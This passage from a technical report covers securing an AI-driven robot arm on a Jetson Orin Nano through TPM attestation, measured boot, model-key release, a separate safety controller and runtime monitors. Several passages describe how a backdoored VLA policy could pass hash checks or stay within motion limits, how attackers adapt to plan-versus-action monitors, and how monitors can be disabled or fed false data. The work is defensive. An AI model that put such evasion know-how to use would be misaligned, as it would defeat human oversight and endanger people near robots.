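3. The robot returns the signed report, a log of the individual measurements and its certificate.
4. The verifier checks the signature, and that a manufacturer it trusts issued the certificate.
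5. It checks that the report contains the number it has just sent, which rules out a replay.
6. It compares the measurements with a list of expected values and sends the result to the relying party.

Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *RFC 9683*, set out a workflow of this kind for network devices with TPMs.

An attacker could try to pass the check by forwarding the random number to an unaltered robot and returning that robot's answer. To prevent this, each robot should have its TPM sign the public key of its current connection along with the random number. The unaltered robot's answer would then contain that robot's key, which doesn't match the attacker's connection.

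### Measurement registers

A TPM keeps measurements in platform configuration registers (PCRs). Software can't write a value of its choice into a register. It can only submit a measurement *m*, which the TPM combines with the old value *r*:

*r*ₙₑw = *H*(*r*ₒₗd followed by *m*)

IETF's *YANG-CHARRA for TPMs* (2022) gives the standard names for adding a measurement (Extend) and signing the registers (Quote). The registers that record start-up reset to zero only when the robot restarts.

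For a bootloader *b*, a kernel *k* and a policy manifest *p*, the register goes through three values:

*r*₁ = *H*(0, *b*), *r*₂ = *H*(*r*₁, *k*), *r*₃ = *H*(*r*₂, *p*)

As a toy example, let the hash *H*(*r*, *m*) be the last two digits of 7*r* + *m*, and let the approved measurements be 12, 34 and 56. An altered kernel has the measurement 35, and a different manifest has 57.

| Start-up | After the bootloader | After the kernel | After the manifest |
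|---|---|---|---|
| Approved software and policy | 12 | 18 | 82 |
| Altered kernel | 12 | 19 | 89 |
| Different manifest | 12 | 18 | 83 |

The altered kernel could submit a false manifest measurement of 49, which would bring the register back to 82. With SHA-256, finding such a number is practically impossible.

Each program has to measure the next one before running it. An altered kernel can submit a false measurement of the policy, but by then the bootloader has already recorded the kernel's measurement. Birkholz and colleagues point out that a TPM depends on other software to collect and supply measurements. The verifier therefore has to trust whatever takes the first measurement.

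The final value doesn't identify which component changed, so the verifier also needs the log. The verifier recomputes the value from the logged measurements and checks that it matches the signed register. The log needs no protection, because an edited log would produce a different value.

This process, called measured boot, records what the robot loads but doesn't block anything, as *Measured Boot and Event Log across TF-A / OP-TEE / U-Boot / Linux* (2024) explains. It can still expose software that secure boot accepts, such as an old Jetson initrd with a valid signature. If UEFI has measured the initrd, the verifier can reject its hash.

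### The firmware TPM on Jetson

Nvidia introduced a firmware TPM for Orin boards in version 6.1 of JetPack, its software package for Jetson. According to Nvidia's *Firmware TPM*, the TPM is a trusted application in OP-TEE that Linux programs reach through a driver. The early bootloader runs before OP-TEE, so it logs its measurements, and the TPM adds them to register 0 once it has started.

According to a reply in the Nvidia forum thread *fTPM still failing with 0xffff0008 after EKS/EKB regeneration*, register 0 covers the second-stage bootloader, the OP-TEE image and UEFI. UEFI records its own measurements in other registers. Nvidia's *Device-Side Operations* describes a tool that calculates the expected value of register 0 from the signed image files. The manufacturer reads the expected values for UEFI's registers from the log of a known good robot. It can then check other robots against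 these values by hand or with attestation software such as Keylime.

None of these measurements covers SmolVLA. Linux's Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), described in RidgeRun's *Measured Boot and Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA)*, can measure files as programs open them. In the forum thread *Access ftpm pcr registers*, an Orin Nano user was trying to add IMA to the kernel. The start-up software systemd can also record measurements, but by default it does so only if systemd-stub started the system.

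A simpler option is for the policy loader to check the signed manifest and the files it lists, add the manifest's hash to an unused register, and only then start inference. If the loader is on a dm-verity file system whose root hash is in the measured initrd, the verifier can follow the chain from the first bootloader to the policy.

#### Giving the TPM an identity

A separate TPM chip arrives with a certificate for its endorsement key, the permanent key that identifies it. With a firmware TPM, the robot's manufacturer has to arrange this. Nvidia's *fTPM Provisioning* describes where the key comes from:

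1. The manufacturer generates a random 256-bit secret for each robot and burns it into the fuses.
2. At start-up, the boot software combines this secret with the robot's serial number and derives a TPM seed from the result.
3. OP-TEE combines the seed with the serial number and a random value from an encrypted file, which gives the endorsement seed.
4. The TPM stores the endorsement seed when it first starts and generates its endorsement key from it.

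The manufacturer does the same calculation on a secure server, so it can get the certificate before building the robot. Nvidia currently supports only this offline method. For a short time, the server holds everything needed to imitate the robot's TPM, and Nvidia tells manufacturers to discard the fuse secret once they have the certificate.

The TPM usually signs reports with an attestation key that it creates for that purpose, rather than with the endorsement key. The verifier uses the endorsement key to confirm that both keys are in the same TPM.

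Someone also has to run the certificate authority, whether the manufacturer, a customer or a specialist such as SecEdge. *SecEdge SEC-TPM development kits available online now* advertises the company's online activation service for Orin. Nvidia's tools include a simulated authority for development, but a verifier shouldn't accept its certificates from a finished robot.

#### What the firmware TPM depends on

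The firmware TPM relies on secure boot. Without it, an attacker could install a bootloader that copies the TPM seed and submits the approved hashes regardless of what it loads. RidgeRun's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM in NVIDIA Jetson platforms)*, a tutorial tested on an Orin Nano, warns that the set-up requires a special package from Nvidia and irreversible fuse burning.

This can be difficult to set up. The developer who started the forum thread about register 0 had an Orin Nano with the necessary fuses burned and a TPM that responded to requests, but registers 0 to 16 contained only zeros after start-up. People who replied suggested mismatched software versions and a known bug that affected some registers. The developer rebuilt everything with matching versions, but the registers stayed empty. A robot in this state can still sign a valid report, but that report doesn't prove anything about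 its software, so the verifier must treat an empty register as a failure.

A separate TPM chip doesn't avoid the problem. According to a reply in *TPM support PCR in L4T UEFI Nvidia EDK2*, Nvidia doesn't support such chips in Jetson's UEFI, so the manufacturer would have to write a driver before the chip could receive UEFI's measurements.

Updates can also stop a robot from proving its identity. A newer edition of Nvidia's *Firmware TPM* warns that moving from Jetson Linux 36.4.4 to 38.4 or later changes how the TPM generates RSA endorsement keys, so the old certificate no longer matches the new key. The manufacturer has to keep the old TPM software, switch to the other key type or issue new certificates.

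### Releasing a model key after the check

Attestation can also determine whether a robot receives a model at all. Birkholz and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wants to keep a model secret, possibly even from the customer who bought the device. For a privately trained version of SmolVLA, it could work like this:

1. The publisher encrypts the policy and installs the encrypted file on the robots.
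2. At start-up, the robot's TEE creates a temporary key pair, and the robot includes the public key in its attestation report.
3. If the report passes, the publisher's server encrypts the model key with that public key and sends it.
4. The TEE recovers the model key and the robot decrypts the policy. It erases the model key when it shuts down.

A thief who copies the drive gets only the encrypted file, and the server can refuse robots with firmware that has a known flaw. This restricts the policy to approved robots, but the owner can still load a different, unencrypted policy onto a robot. The workshop's machines would have to check the robot's report and refuse it if the policy isn't approved.

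On a Jetson, an attacker who gains root access after the check can still copy the decrypted weights from memory. A protected virtual machine like ASGARD's would prevent this.

A robot without a network connection can use sealing instead. The TPM stores the model key and releases it only when chosen registers hold particular values. An update that changes those registers would lock the robot out of its model, so the update software has to seal the key to the new values before the robot restarts.

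### What a valid report leaves open

The registers reflect the files as they were when the robot measured them. If an attacker later gains root access through a flaw like those in the Unitree robots, the registers still hold their approved values and the TPM still signs valid reports. A magnetic pulse that corrupts SmolVLA's weights after loading doesn't change the registers either.

Repeating the check every minute can reveal a restart with other software or a new policy loaded through the proper loader, but not a change that someone makes directly in memory.

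Some attacks alter the data a program uses, such as the normalization scale *σ*, but not its code. Even rechecking the code while the program runs would miss such a change.

A correct hash also does not show how the policy behaves, so a model that already had a backdoor when the publisher signed it would pass.

The report doesn't prove that the approved policy is the program that moves the arm. Birkholz and colleagues describe composite devices, in which each part produces its own report and a main part collects them. On a robot, a motor controller could report its firmware and the public key it uses to check commands. That would show that the controller accepts commands only from the approved policy, as long as no other program can use the matching private key. The SO-101's servos can't check a command's sender this way.

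### Attesting a program while it runs

TrustZone has no built-in way to attest programs. *WaTZ* (Ménétrey, Pasin and colleagues, 2022) adds attestation to OP-TEE for programs in WebAssembly, a portable code format that isolates each program. WaTZ copies a program into the secure world's memory, hashes it and runs that same copy. It signs the hash with a key derived from the hardware root of trust.

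Linux can't alter the copy between the measurement and the run, which closes one of the gaps above. However, programs took up to 2.12 times as long to run as ordinary ones. WaTZ needs only 265 kB of storage, but the secure world's small memory and lack of a GPU would still rule out SmolVLA. The researchers tested a database and a small neural-network library. Their security claims don't cover physical attacks on memory or the restoration of old stored data.

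#### WarpGuard

*WarpGuard* (Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) attests what a program does on the processor and the GPU together. The team, most of whom work at Nvidia, built a prototype on an Orin Nano, the example arm's computer. Their motivating case is a robot with a separate safety monitor that checks the computation and can slow or stop the robot before an unsafe action reaches the motors.

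In control-flow attestation, the developer maps every permitted jump between the pieces of a program before deployment. While the program runs, added code records its jumps, and the verifier compares them with the map. If an attacker exploits a memory error to divert the program, the record contains a jump that isn't on the map.

A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, far too many to record separately. Nvidia's GPUs execute them in groups of 32, called warps, whose active threads follow the same instructions. WarpGuard writes one 16-byte record per warp, which reduces the number of records by a factor of up to 32. If the threads of a warp take different paths, each subgroup gets its own record.

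WarpGuard also records which GPU program the processor starts, where in the program's code it starts, and how many threads it uses. This matters because an attacker might start the wrong program without altering any code. Lindenmeier and colleagues give the example of replacing a robot's obstacle detector with another approved network that finds no obstacle in most images.

| Attack | Evidence from the prototype |
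|---|---|
| Diverting the processor's program | Records it, but doesn't check the records |
| Diverting a GPU program | Detected it in one demonstration |
| Altering a GPU program's code | No demonstration, but the program's hash should change |
| Starting a different approved GPU program | No demonstration, and a person has to inspect the records |
| Changing the number of threads | No demonstration, and a person has to inspect the records |

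The prototype demonstrates only part of the design. It also identifies GPU programs with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit hash that isn't designed to resist deliberate forgery. A product would need a cryptographic hash such as SHA-256.

The researchers measured the slowdown on eight TensorRT networks for tasks such as recognising objects. The networks ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when only the start of each function was recorded, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when every block of instructions was recorded. If SmolVLA slowed by the same factors, an inference would take 0.21 to 0.78 seconds with function-level recording and 1.7 to 13.5 seconds with block-level recording. The arm's queue lasts about a second after each request, so only function-level recording could keep the arm moving, and in the worst case the arm would act on noticeably older images.

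Most of the delay comes from the general-purpose tools that insert the recording code. Tracing hardware in some processors can do the recording instead with less than 5% overhead, but Lindenmeier and colleagues know of no publicly available equivalent for Nvidia's GPUs.

WarpGuard relies on the operating system, the GPU drivers and Nvidia's CUDA software being uncompromised, so it doesn't protect against an attacker with root access. It is meant to counter attackers who exploit the inference program, for instance through manipulated sensor data. It doesn't cover GPU code that frameworks such as PyTorch generate while running. An attacker who controls a GPU program might also erase its records before the processor collects them.

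For a VLA policy, WarpGuard's biggest gap is that it checks instructions but not weights. A backdoored version of SmolVLA can run exactly the same GPU programs as the approved version, so the loader still has to measure the manifest.

### Offline robots, updates and privacy

A robot in a mine may be unable to reach the verifier when it arrives at a gate. Birkholz and colleagues distinguish two arrangements. In the background-check model, the gate forwards the robot's report to the verifier and waits for the result. In the passport model, the robot obtains a signed result in advance and shows it to the gate.

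A passport valid for eight hours would cover a shift, but the robot could restart with different software before the passport expires. TPM reports include a restart count, which the verifier can put in the passport. The gate can then ask the robot for a fresh report and compare the counts. A site with many robots could also run its own verifier on the local network.

Expected values change with every update. If a fleet may use any of four firmware versions, three kernels and five policies, a single register that records all three components has 4 × 3 × 5 = 60 acceptable final values. A verifier that checks the log entry by entry needs only 4 + 3 + 5 = 12 hashes. Whoever publishes an update should sign its expected hashes and send them to the verifier before the first robot installs it. The operator should keep the old hashes valid during the rollout and then delete them, so that nobody can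 return a robot to the old version unnoticed.

One list for the whole fleet can't cover files that differ between robots, such as the camera calibration. The loader can measure the installer's manifest separately, and the verifier can store the manifest's hash with the robot's serial number.

The list of exact software versions in an attestation report also helps an attacker pick out robots with known flaws, and a permanent attestation key lets different sites recognise the same robot. To limit these risks, a delivery robot could use a different key for each site, and the verifier could tell the site only whether the robot passed.

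Direct Anonymous Attestation lets a device prove that it belongs to a group of genuine devices without revealing which one it is. *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a 2024 proposal by Birkholz, Newton and colleagues to fit this method into the roles defined in *RFC 9334*. The method would be a poor choice inside a warehouse, where the operator needs to know which robot has failed.

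### When a check fails in mid-task

The best time to check a robot's software and model is after it loads the policy and before it switches on the motors, because refusing to start is usually safe. A later check can still fail if the robot restarts or loads another policy, or if the publisher withdraws a version that robots are using.

Birkholz and colleagues suggest that a device that fails attestation could lose some of its access, go out of service or go for repair. They also describe a watchdog, a timer in protected hardware that restarts a device unless it regularly receives fresh attestation results. It defends against malware that blocks updates. An automatic restart makes sense for a router, but it could make a robot fall over or drop what it is carrying. RidgeRun describes a server that cuts an infected machine off from the network. If the robot gets its action chunks from a remote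 policy server, this also cuts off its commands mid-movement.

The response should therefore depend on what went wrong:

| Result of the check | Possible cause | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| No answer from the verifier | Network failure or jamming | Carry on until the last result expires, then pause at a safe point |
| A known but outdated version | A missed update | Finish the task, then update, unless the old version is dangerous |
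| An unknown policy or unknown firmware | Model substitution or a faulty update | Stop using new action chunks, come to a safe stop and wait for inspection |
| An invalid signature or an old random number | Impersonation, a replay or a fault | Other machines ignore its messages, and the operator finds the real robot |

Treating a missing answer like a wrong one would let anyone with a radio jammer stop the whole fleet, but ignoring missing answers would let an attacker avoid the check by blocking it. Having each successful check expire after a set time limits both problems, and that time should be shorter for a robot that works near people.

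A safe stop also depends on the task. If the example arm is holding a cup of hot coffee, it should keep its servos powered and hold its position, since cutting the power would make it drop the cup. A mobile robot in a doorway may need to move clear first. The software that failed the check shouldn't control the stop or any movement before it, so the robot needs a controller that can handle both without that software.

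## Limiting what a compromised policy can make the robot do

A safety controller is a separate processor or circuit that can limit or stop the motors regardless of what the policy commands. On the example arm, it could be a microcontroller wired between the Orin Nano and the servos. The Orin Nano would send target positions to the microcontroller, and only the microcontroller would have access to the servos and their power switch.

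Besides running on a separate processor, the controller needs a power source other than the Orin Nano, because otherwise one electrical fault could disable both. The Orin Nano also must not be able to install software on the controller, or an attacker with root access could remove the limits. The controller has to read the joint positions directly from the servos, because the attacker can falsify any reading that passes through Linux. Some commercial arms already use a separate processor for safety. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports a teardown of Universal Robots' UR3 that found the safety logic on its own microcontroller, but describes that chip as unsuitable for safety-critical work.

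### Five checks

The controller passes a command to a joint only if all of these conditions hold:

- Joint range: *L* ≤ *q*ₖ ≤ *U*
- Speed: |*q*ₖ − *q*ₖ₋₁| ≤ *V*Δ*t*
- Torque: |*τ*| ≤ *M*
- Separation from people: *d* ≥ (*h* + *r*)*T* + *s*
- Message age: *t* − *t*ₙ ≤ *A*

Here *q*ₖ is the new target position and *q*ₖ₋₁ the previous one, *L* and *U* are the ends of the joint's range, and *V* is the speed limit. The example arm receives 30 commands a second, so Δ*t* is 1/30 of a second and a limit of 60° a second allows steps of up to 2°. Capping the torque *τ*, which the controller can estimate from the motor's current, limits how hard the arm pushes against an obstacle. The limit on message age works like the expiry time for action chunks from a remote server.

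The separation check requires *d* ≥ (*h* + *r*)*T* + *s*, where *d* is the distance to the nearest person, *h* and *r* are the speeds of the person and the robot towards each other, *T* is the reaction time and *s* is the braking distance. If a hand approaches at 2 m/s and the gripper at 0.3 m/s, a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a braking distance of 2 cm give a minimum separation of 25 cm. The controller needs its own distance sensor for this check.

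The software should accept a command only when every comparison is true. Comparing NaN with a limit always gives false, so a program that instead rejects steps larger than the limit would let NaN through.

Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* lists similar conditions for its arms, which stop immediately if a command breaks one. They cover position, speed, acceleration and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The Franka Research 3 also lowers a joint's speed limit near the end of its range:

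*V*(*q*) = √(2*b*(*U* − *q*)) − *c*

For the first joint, *b* is 6 rad/s² and *c* is 0.66 rad/s, and the limit never exceeds 150° a second. With 5.7° (0.1 rad) of travel left, the joint can move at most 25° a second.

Franka's arms also check whether commands arrive on time. According to Franka Robotics' *Minimum system and network requirements*, the arm extrapolates its movement when a command is missing and stops after 20 missing commands in a row, or about 20 ms at one command per millisecond.

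LeRobot also has an optional step limit, called `max_relative_target` in Hugging Face's *LeRobot documentation*. It helps against bugs but not against an attacker with root access, because it runs on the policy computer.

### How far one bad chunk can move the arm

A new chunk normally takes over after 19 commands, or 19/30 ≈ 0.63 seconds. In that time a joint can turn by at most *V* × 19/30:

| Speed limit | Largest step | Joint movement in 0.63 s | Gripper travel, 30 cm from the joint |
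|---|---|---|---|
| 30°/s | 1° | 19° | 10 cm |
| 60°/s | 2° | 38° | 20 cm |
| 150°/s | 5° | 95° | 50 cm |
| 300°/s | 10° | 190° | 99 cm |

The 5° step is Trossen Robotics' default for another arm, ALOHA. At the example arm's command rate, it would still let the gripper swing half a metre before the next chunk, or further if several joints moved together.

These distances assume the next chunk is good. If it never arrives, the arm can carry out all 50 actions in the current chunk, moving 100° at 60° a second. If the policy is compromised, the next chunk will be bad as well. The speed limit then gives people time to move away, but only the joint range and the separation check limit where the arm can go.

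Very low limits interfere with normal work. In simulated tests by Yu and colleagues, a fixed rule that clipped and smoothed movements cut the policy's success rate from 93.0% to 82.2% when nothing was wrong. A manufacturer should therefore record the speeds the task requires and set the limits slightly above them.

Clipping, which shortens a step to the permitted size, is also the wrong response to a corrupted plan. If the plan jumps by 100°, an arm with a 60° limit still moves 38° towards the wrong position before the next chunk. Rejecting the whole chunk is better. The previous chunk still has about 26 actions left at that point, nearly 0.9 seconds of movement, so the policy has time to compute another. But the controller has to receive the complete chunk in advance. If it receives one target position at a time, the arm will already have carried out the earlier steps by the time the bad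 one arrives.

### What the filter would stop

The fault experiments by Horvath and colleagues show how well a simple filter might work. A filter with the joint limits and a 10° step limit stops every erratic plan but none of the silent faults, because the researchers used the same two limits to separate these classes. The share of harmful plans that it stops therefore depends on which part of the policy the pulse hits:

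| Where the pulse hit | Silent | Erratic | Share of these plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision encoder, side camera | 7.2% | 0.0% | None |
| Language model | 3.8% | 0.3% | About 7% |
| Language model and last refinement step (two pulses) | 4.4% | 4.4% | Half |
| Last refinement steps | 0.0% | 10.6% | All |

The filter works best against the most violent movements. A stricter step limit wouldn't reliably catch the silent faults, because their typical change of 21 to 26°, spread over 19 commands, is little more than 1° per command.

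A deliberate attacker can evade the limits even more easily by learning them and staying within them. A backdoored policy could slowly put a full cup down just beyond the edge of the table. The limits also don't block a replayed chunk that lowers the gripper onto someone's hand, because the joint positions are the same as in the harmless original. Only a sensor that detects the hand can distinguish the two cases.

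More advanced safety filters do take the surroundings into account. They choose the command closest to the policy's own that still meets a safety condition. One type, the control barrier function, limits the approach speed *v* to an obstacle at distance *d*:

*v* ≤ *λ*(*d* − *D*)

If the minimum distance *D* is 20 cm and *λ* is 2 per second, the robot may approach at up to 0.6 m/s from 50 cm away, but only 0.1 m/s from 25 cm. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) describes a filter called ATACOM that similarly corrects commands about 60 times a second, faster than many policies can produce them.

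Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Not an Accident* that a filter's guarantees hold only if its settings suit the task and the surroundings. They caused failures in all seven filters they tested, in simulation and on a Unitree G1. The fixed limits on speed and torque should therefore stay in place underneath a more advanced filter.

### Comparing the camera images with the movement

ActFovea, the monitor by Yu and colleagues, checks whether the camera images change as the robot's movements should make them change:

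1. It uses the joint positions and recent actions to predict where the gripper should appear in each image and how it should move.
2. It compares this with the gripper's position and movement in the actual images, and checks whether the images are new.
3. It combines the differences into a risk score, which it smooths over time.
4. Fixed rules identify the likely cause, such as delayed images or drifting actions.
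5. If the problem seems correctable, ActFovea can repair the image, run the policy again and check the new chunk, or it can slow the arm. If the images are frozen, it stops the arm.

The researchers tested it with the π₀ policy on 40 simulated tasks, with 2,000 episodes for each condition:

| Disturbance | Success without ActFovea | Success with ActFovea |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.6–93.0% | 93.0–93.8% |
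| Drifting actions | 83.1% | 90.1% |
| Images three frames late | 76.2% | 86.0% |
| Pattern over part of the image | 49.3% | 90.3% |
| Frozen images | 3.05% | 0%, with a safe stop every time |

With the stop function, the arm carried out an average of only two more small actions after detecting frozen images, compared with 259 without it. For drifting actions, computing new chunks more often achieved 89.9% success, almost as good as ActFovea.

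Yu and colleagues report no general detection rate, false-alarm rate or processing time. Success in undisturbed episodes didn't fall, so false alarms can't have ruined many tasks, though they may have slowed some down. Each time ActFovea reruns the policy, the example arm would need another 112.5 ms. The arm has time for about four reruns per chunk, but would have time for none with the slower portable software.

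ActFovea doesn't protect a robot whose computer the attacker controls. The attacker could switch ActFovea off, give it false images and joint positions that match each other, or change the action chunk after the check. Yu and colleagues exclude changes after the check from their threat model. The comparison between images and movement could run on a separate computer with its own camera and connection to the servos, but Yu and colleagues didn't test that arrangement.

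*OGAM* (2026) reports detection rates for a different monitor, which checks whether the policy attends to the right object. Across four policies, it detected 87 to 100% of failures and wrongly stopped 3 to 5% of successful attempts. These were ordinary failures after someone reworded the instruction, not attacks. The median stop came after 5 to 12 seconds, too late to prevent a sudden lunge.

When failures are rare, even a 4% false-stop rate can make most stops false. If 10 of 1,000 tasks go wrong and the monitor detects them all, it also stops about 40 of the other 990, so about 40 of its 50 stops are false. *RESCUE* (2026) tested what happens when a robot acts on such alarms, using 1,562 episodes and 128,340 alternative continuations of those episodes. Some monitors with good detection scores did more harm than good once the researchers counted false alarms and the downsides of intervening.

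An attacker can also adapt to a monitor. In *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a check that compared a policy's written plan with its actions caught simple text attacks almost perfectly but did no better than chance against an attacker who accounted for it. Such monitors are useful as an early warning, but the safety controller's limits shouldn't depend on them.

### What counts as a safe stop

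Machinery standards distinguish several kinds of stop, including category 0, which cuts power to the motors at once, and category 1, which uses power to bring the machine to rest and then cuts it. Neither is always right even for the example arm, because cutting the power can make it drop its load. If the arm instead holds its position with the power on, it may keep pressing on a hand it has trapped. The controller could hold the position with a torque limit low enough for a person to push the arm away, but that limit may be too low to support a heavy load.

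The 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, calls for a stop that doesn't unintentionally release the load, according to the machinery-safety company IBF Solutions.

A walking robot is harder to stop because it needs power and working software to stay upright. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, built a Siemens safety system around a Unitree G1 that carried small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre cell. When someone broke a light beam or pressed the emergency stop, a certified safety controller outside the robot sent a stop command by radio. Software on the G1's ordinary Linux computer received the command and made the balancing policy keep the robot standing still. The robot also stood still if the radio link failed.

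Certified components cover this chain only until the command leaves the external controller. In a comparable Siemens design for ordinary machines, the parts that detect a hazard and decide to stop have about six dangerous failures per billion hours, and two switches then cut the power. Ding and colleagues could not give a similar figure for the G1's response. The failure rates also include only random faults, not attacks. An attacker with root access to the computer that receives the command could presumably make it ignore the command.

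A walking robot cannot stop upright from every state. *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots* (2026) defines the safe-stoppable envelope as the set of states from which a backup controller can reliably reach a stable stance. The safety controller has to intervene before the robot leaves this envelope, for example by limiting its walking speed. Once the robot is outside the envelope, a controlled fall may be the better choice. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) presents a method for choosing between stopping upright and a controlled fall, which brought a simulated G1 to a stable stand from 96.4% of 179,650 starting states.

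For security, the backup controller has to run on hardware that the policy computer can't change. The controller also has to contain the balancing software, which makes it far more complicated than the five checks for an arm and gives an attacker more code to exploit. ISO lists its standard for self-balancing industrial robots, ISO/CD 25785-1, as a committee draft. The draft excludes robots in homes and other non-industrial places.

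### Forcing the robot to stop

Every rule that stops a robot also gives an attacker a way to stop it. An attacker can trigger a stop by sending a target outside the joint range from a compromised policy computer, or by jamming the radio so that messages expire. *Security Landscape for Robotics* (2019) gives the example of a company that attacks a competitor's software emergency stop to halt its production. A forced stop at the wrong moment could also make a walking robot fall.

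An attack can also stop a robot without triggering an alarm. Yu and colleagues cite FreezeVLA, which uses manipulated images to make a policy stop acting. A motionless arm doesn't exceed any limit, so the safety controller would need a separate timer that warns someone when a task takes too long.

The controller can make forced stops less disruptive by responding in stages. It might reject a single bad chunk and continue with the previous one, pause after several bad chunks in a row, and require a person to restart the robot if the problem returns. Ding and colleagues' cell requires a manual restart after every stop. This prevents the robot from moving again while someone is still in the cell, but it lets an attacker who can easily trigger stops keep the operators busy restarting the robot.

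The emergency stop button should be wired directly to the safety controller, so that anyone nearby can stop the robot without a password but an attacker on the network can't trigger the stop. Liu and colleagues recommend that anyone testing a runtime defence report how often it intervenes and how often the robot recovers, along with the gain in safety, the added delay and the success rate on normal tasks.

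### Attacks on the safety controller itself

Attackers can bypass all these limits if they can reprogram the controller. *Cybersecurity in Robotics* (2021) describes a demonstration on an industrial transport robot whose laser scanners could cut power to the motors through a separate safety controller. The controller was on the robot's internal network and still had its default password. After researchers altered its program over Wi-Fi, the robot detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them. They could have used the same access to disable the emergency stop. The manufacturer has since fixed the problem.

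Mobile Industrial Robots' *PSA-007* reports the same weakness in the company's robots shipped before June 2020, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. Later robots have individual passwords, and the company told owners of older ones to change theirs.

Attackers can also compromise a robot through an unsigned update. *SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security, describes altered firmware on an industrial robot's handheld control panel. The firmware remained after a restart and showed the operator a false robot state. The survey adds that humanoids mostly use unsigned firmware.

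Feng and colleagues list signed firmware, command checks and hardware interlocks (circuits that block the motors unless certain conditions hold) as defenses against compromised controllers. A safety controller should also have rollback protection and its own signing key, so that a stolen key for the policy software can't be used to sign the safety controller's firmware. Its programming port should have no connection to the policy computer, and a physical switch inside the case could block updates during normal operation. The same switch should block changes to the limits, since raising *V* from 60 to 300° a second is as useful to an attacker as replacing the firmware.

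The controller for the example arm can be simple enough to test thoroughly. It needs to accept only one kind of fixed-length message, containing target positions, a sequence number and an authentication code. It needs no Wi-Fi, file system or chatbot, the kinds of functions attackers used to take over the Unitree robots. A magnetic pulse could still disturb it, so a stricter design would use two processors that check each other and allow movement only when both agree.

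## Which protections current embedded platforms support

The Orin Nano in the example arm is one of several embedded computers that a robot manufacturer could choose. The table compares it with Jetson Thor, Nvidia's larger robot computer, and with four alternatives: Qualcomm's Dragonwing IQ-9075, NXP's i.MX 95, Texas Instruments' AM69A and, as the low-cost case, the Raspberry Pi Compute Module 5. It uses these marks:

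- Default: works on a new board with the standard software.
- Configure: the hardware supports it, but the robot's manufacturer has to set it up.
- Absent: the board doesn't have it.
- Undocumented: the chip maker's guides don't describe it.
- Unconfirmed: there is no firm evidence either way.

| Protection | Orin Nano | Thor | IQ-9075 | i.MX 95 | AM69A | Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
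| Fused secure boot | Configure | Configure | Configure | Configure | Configure | Configure |
| TEE | Default | Default | Default | Default | Default | Absent from the standard software |
| TPM | Configure (firmware) | Configure (firmware) | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Absent, but accepts a separate chip |
| Memory encryption | Default | Default | Unconfirmed | Configure | Unconfirmed | Undocumented |
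| Error-correcting memory | Absent | Unconfirmed (IGX Thor has it) | Unconfirmed | Configure | Configure | Default, inside the memory chips only |
| Accelerator inside the protected boundary | Undocumented | Undocumented | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Absent |
| Separate safety processor | Unconfirmed | Unconfirmed | Configure | Configure | Configure | Absent |

The Jetson entries are based mainly on Nvidia's guides. The other entries are based on general product descriptions and are less certain, so a manufacturer should check them against the manual for the exact module.

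All of these boards ship with fused secure boot disabled, because the fuses have to hold a hash of the robot manufacturer's own key, which the chip maker can't know in advance.

The Raspberry Pi's error correction works inside each memory chip, so it doesn't protect data moving from the chip to the processor. A magnetic pulse could also corrupt data during that transfer.

The safety processors in the Qualcomm, NXP and Texas Instruments chips are small real-time cores that can run the position and speed checks without Linux. However, they share a chip and usually a power supply with the policy computer, so a separate microcontroller is safer for the example arm.

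No entry shows a GPU or neural processor that customers can place inside the protected boundary. Nvidia's security overview includes authentication for programs on the Jetson's vision accelerator, a small unit for image processing, but nothing similar for the GPU that runs SmolVLA. When Thor came out, *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) presented a feature that divides its GPU into isolated parts. Ten months later, Nvidia's *Jetson Linux Release Notes r39.2* (2026) still listed the feature as a preview and excluded Orin boards and the smaller Thor module.

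Robots that need precise timing use a real-time version of the Linux kernel. According to the same release notes, Nvidia's script for building this kernel turns off KVM, Linux's hypervisor, which is an obstacle to running protected virtual machines. A manufacturer who wanted both real-time control and a design like ASGARD's would have to change the kernel and test the combination.

Texas Instruments documents one part of the chain that Nvidia leaves to the manufacturer. Its Linux guide for the AM62L shows how to extend authenticated boot to the root file system with dm-verity, and describes disk encryption with a firmware TPM. The encryption design also uses a replay-protected area of the storage chip, which could hold a robot's minimum policy version. The AM62L has no AI accelerator and would be far too slow for SmolVLA, so someone would have to confirm that the same steps work on the AM69A.

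### Getting the protections to work on a Jetson

Nvidia sells its development kits unfused because buyers need to install their own software on them. If a company builds a prototype from a kit and then ships the same set-up to customers, anyone who can reach the board's recovery port could replace its boot software.

#### Choosing the fuses

Nvidia's *Quick Start Guide to Enable Secure Boot for Jetson Thor* gives the commands for a trial run and for burning the fuses. Nvidia recommends creating all 16 signing keys first, even if the manufacturer needs only one, because the manufacturer cannot burn the others later.

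Several other choices become permanent at the same moment. One fuse value combines them, with each bit turning on one function:

| Bit | Function | Signatures only, in the 38.4 guide | Signatures only, in the quick-start guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Lets the manufacturer revoke keys | Off | On |
| 9 | Marks the manufacturer's key as valid | On | On |
| 13 | Enables the firmware TPM | Off | On |

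The two example values are 0x200 and 0x2220. A manufacturer who copied the first would get working secure boot without key revocation or a firmware TPM, and could probably never add them after burning the last fuse. A manufacturer that might want remote attestation later has to enable it before shipping its first robot.

The sample files also contain secret keys, some with obvious patterns such as 112233. Nvidia warns in the 38.4 guide that its values are only for demonstration. If a manufacturer burned them anyway, every robot would permanently have keys that anyone can look up.

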